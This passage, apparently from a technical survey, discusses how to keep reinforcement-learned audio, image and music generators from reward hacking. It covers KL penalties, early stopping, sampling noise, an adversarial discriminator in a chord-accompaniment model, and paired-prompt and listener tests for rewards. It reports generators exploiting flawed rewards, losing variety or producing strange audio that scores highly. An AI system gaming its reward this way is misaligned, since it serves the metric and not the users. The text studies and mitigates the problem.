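A KL penalty penalizes the generator when its predictions differ from those of the starting model. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) adjusted the penalty's weight to keep an image generator at a small, nearly constant distance from its starting point. With a suitable weight, the generator could match the reward of a version trained without the penalty and keep its image quality, though training took longer.

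In the image-generation experiments, early stopping was not equivalent to the penalty. One likely reason is that the penalty keeps reversing changes that don't raise the reward, whereas early stopping leaves earlier drift in place. Training on predicted human preferences without the penalty maintained image quality, but variety collapsed.

Other image studies mostly agree that the penalty helps, but differ on its drawbacks. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) reports that a weight of 0.01 significantly improved most of the scores that training had not targeted. In *Flow-DPPO* (2026), a weight of 0.001 reduced early reward hacking without lowering any reward at the end of training. *iADD* (2026) also found less hacking with a penalty, but the penalized version did worse than the paper's own method, which uses no penalty.

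There is less evidence on drift penalties in audio. In the speech experiments by Asonitis and colleagues, a drift penalty didn't prevent the collapse with SCOREQ. Among the systems trained with GRPO, Resonate gives the penalty a weight of 0.04 and AutoSynth uses no penalty. The *StepAudio 3 Gen Technical Report* describes a system that uses a small weight and relies mainly on clipping, which limits the size of each update. Clipping doesn't limit how far the model drifts over many updates, and Wang and colleagues found in GRPO-Guard that in some generators it can fail to limit even individual updates.

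The penalty is also the same for useful and harmful changes of the same size. If making every bark louder raises the score and takes only a small change to the generator, the penalty will do little to prevent it. Learning to put three events in order may require a much larger change and so incur a larger penalty.

Early stopping limits how far training moves the model, so its effect depends on when training stops. Wang, Yang and colleagues trained one music generator for 200 updates with Music Flamingo as the judge. The checkpoints at 50 and 100 updates did better on CLAP, SongEval and Audiobox than those at 150 and 200, yet the judge's score kept rising. For their main comparison, they decided in advance to stop at 125 updates for every judge. This avoids picking a checkpoint because it happens to do well on the reported metrics, but a single stopping point is unlikely to suit every judge.

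Sampling noise affects how far the generator explores within each group of clips. In Li and colleagues' method, the noise at time t of the generation process (1 is pure noise, 0 the finished clip) is

$$\sigma_t = a\sqrt{\frac{t}{1-t}}$$

Raising the noise level a makes the clips in a group more varied, which gives GRPO more differences to compare. It also weakens the KL penalty and makes the group more likely to include strange audio with an undeserved high score. A smaller a therefore restricts training in two ways, but if it is too small, the clips will hardly differ. The paper's warning about reward hacking at a = 0.9 fits this account, but the warning has little evidence behind it.

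### A discriminator that compares outputs with real data

A developer can penalize outputs that don't resemble real examples, instead of keeping the generator close to its starting point. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) applies this method to a model that plays chords along with a live melody. The model must choose each chord without knowing the next melody note. Its main reward measures how well the melody and chords fit together, partly through the cosine between two embeddings, much like CLAP. Models trained on this reward tended to repeat a few safe chords.

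The solution was to train a second network, called a discriminator, to tell the model's chord sequences from those in real songs. If D is the discriminator's estimate that a sequence y is real, the model receives an extra reward of

$$R_{\text{adv}} = -\log\big(1 - D(y)\big)$$

The extra reward is 0.11 when the discriminator's output, D, is 0.1 and 2.30 when D is 0.9. The discriminator keeps learning as the model changes, so a trick that works early on may stop working. But if the discriminator learns too fast, the model can't find a way to improve, so after a warm-up period it updates only when the average extra reward over the last three updates is above 1, which corresponds to a D of about 0.63.

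Harmony in the table is the share of moments when the melody note belongs to the chord. Diversity is roughly the effective number of distinct chord patterns:

| Model | Harmony | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.368 | 29.5 |
| Rewards without discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 |
| Rewards with discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 |
| Real songs | 0.727 | 27.9 |

The discriminator restored most of the lost diversity without reducing harmony. Both trained models also had a KL penalty, so the penalty alone was not enough to prevent the loss, though its weight was only 0.001. The diversity measure is less independent than the harmony measure because it uses an encoder from one of the reward models.

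Twelve musicians who played with the system rated it higher than an earlier system without a discriminator for speed of adaptation and sense of control. The earlier system was also trained on less varied data, so the discriminator may not account for all of the difference in ratings.

The method has its own failures. Doubling the discriminator's weight lowered harmony to 0.456. Without a set of handwritten rules in the reward, the model produced invalid chord sequences, even though the discriminator still penalized unrealistic output.

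This setting differs greatly from generating audio from text prompts, because the input is a melody and the output is a sequence of chord symbols from a fixed list, which is much simpler than a waveform. The discriminator receives only the chords, so it scores their realism and leaves the match with the melody to the other rewards. A similar discriminator for sound effects might catch noise, padding or endlessly repeated barks, but a realistic clip of a dog would pass even if the prompt also included a car. It might also learn to detect faint traces of the generator's audio compression and penalize every generated clip for them.

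### Testing a new reward

No single safeguard covers both missing events and strange audio, so a developer needs to test a new reward before and during training. The easiest test uses pairs of prompts and needs no listeners. To test whether the reward detects the order of events, the developer can use the prompt "a dog barks, then a car starts" and a second prompt with the events reversed. The developer makes a clip for each prompt by joining the same two recordings in opposite orders, then scores both clips against both prompts. Using both prompts cancels out any tendency of the reward to score one clip higher regardless of the prompt.

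In the test for presence, the second prompt is "a dog barks", which leaves out the car, and the second clip replaces the car with an unrelated sound of similar loudness. The clip with the car should score higher on the full prompt. If it leads by just as much on "a dog barks", the score may simply be higher for clips with engine sounds.

Random guessing will rarely get more than 114 of 200 independent comparisons (57%) right. If a score gets fewer than that right on either order or presence, training should not start unless another reward covers the failed property. LAION-CLAP's 53.2% on reversed clips would fail, while T-CLAP's 72.0% would pass.

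Wang, Yang and colleagues ran similar checks on their judges. They tested whether the score fell when they replaced the requested instruments with others, and whether a judge gave every dimension the same rating. Their reward for musical key failed its check. They trained a generator on it anyway, and the generator never got better at matching the key.

The next test measures how often the reward agrees with listeners when comparing clips for the same prompt. The developer could generate six clips for each of 50 prompts with the model that is about to be trained, and have several people rate how well each clip matches its prompt. Among pairs of clips with the same prompt and different average ratings, the agreement rate is the share in which the reward scores the listeners' preferred clip higher. The developer should compute a 95% interval for this rate by resampling whole prompts, because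 the 15 pairs for each prompt share the same six clips. If the interval includes 50%, training should not begin.

This test is worth repeating on clips from later checkpoints. If agreement has fallen to chance, that is a reason to stop training, even if every automatic score is still rising. Either the score has failed on the new clips, or the remaining differences are too small for it to detect.

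Training with SCOREQ as the reward ruined the speech generator, even though SCOREQ's scores had agreed well with listeners' ratings beforehand. The last test is therefore to have people rate the output at several checkpoints, including the starting model. Wu, Chin and colleagues' protocol is a reasonable template. Their listeners heard clips in random order, without knowing which system had made each one, and rated alignment and quality separately from 1 to 5. For a checkpoint test, listeners should also hear several clips for the same prompt, since ratings of single clips can't reveal a loss of variety.

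Ten clips per checkpoint is too few. The standard error of about 0.27 estimated for Resonate's ten-clip test would fall to about 0.09 with ninety clips and the same number of raters. Training should stop if the relevance rating falls by more than about 0.2 from an earlier checkpoint, or if it fails to rise at two checkpoints in a row while the reward keeps rising. It should also stop if quality or variety clearly falls. The developer can then go back to the checkpoint with the best ratings, but should compare it with the starting model again on new prompts, because picking the best of several checkpoints partly selects for lucky ratings.
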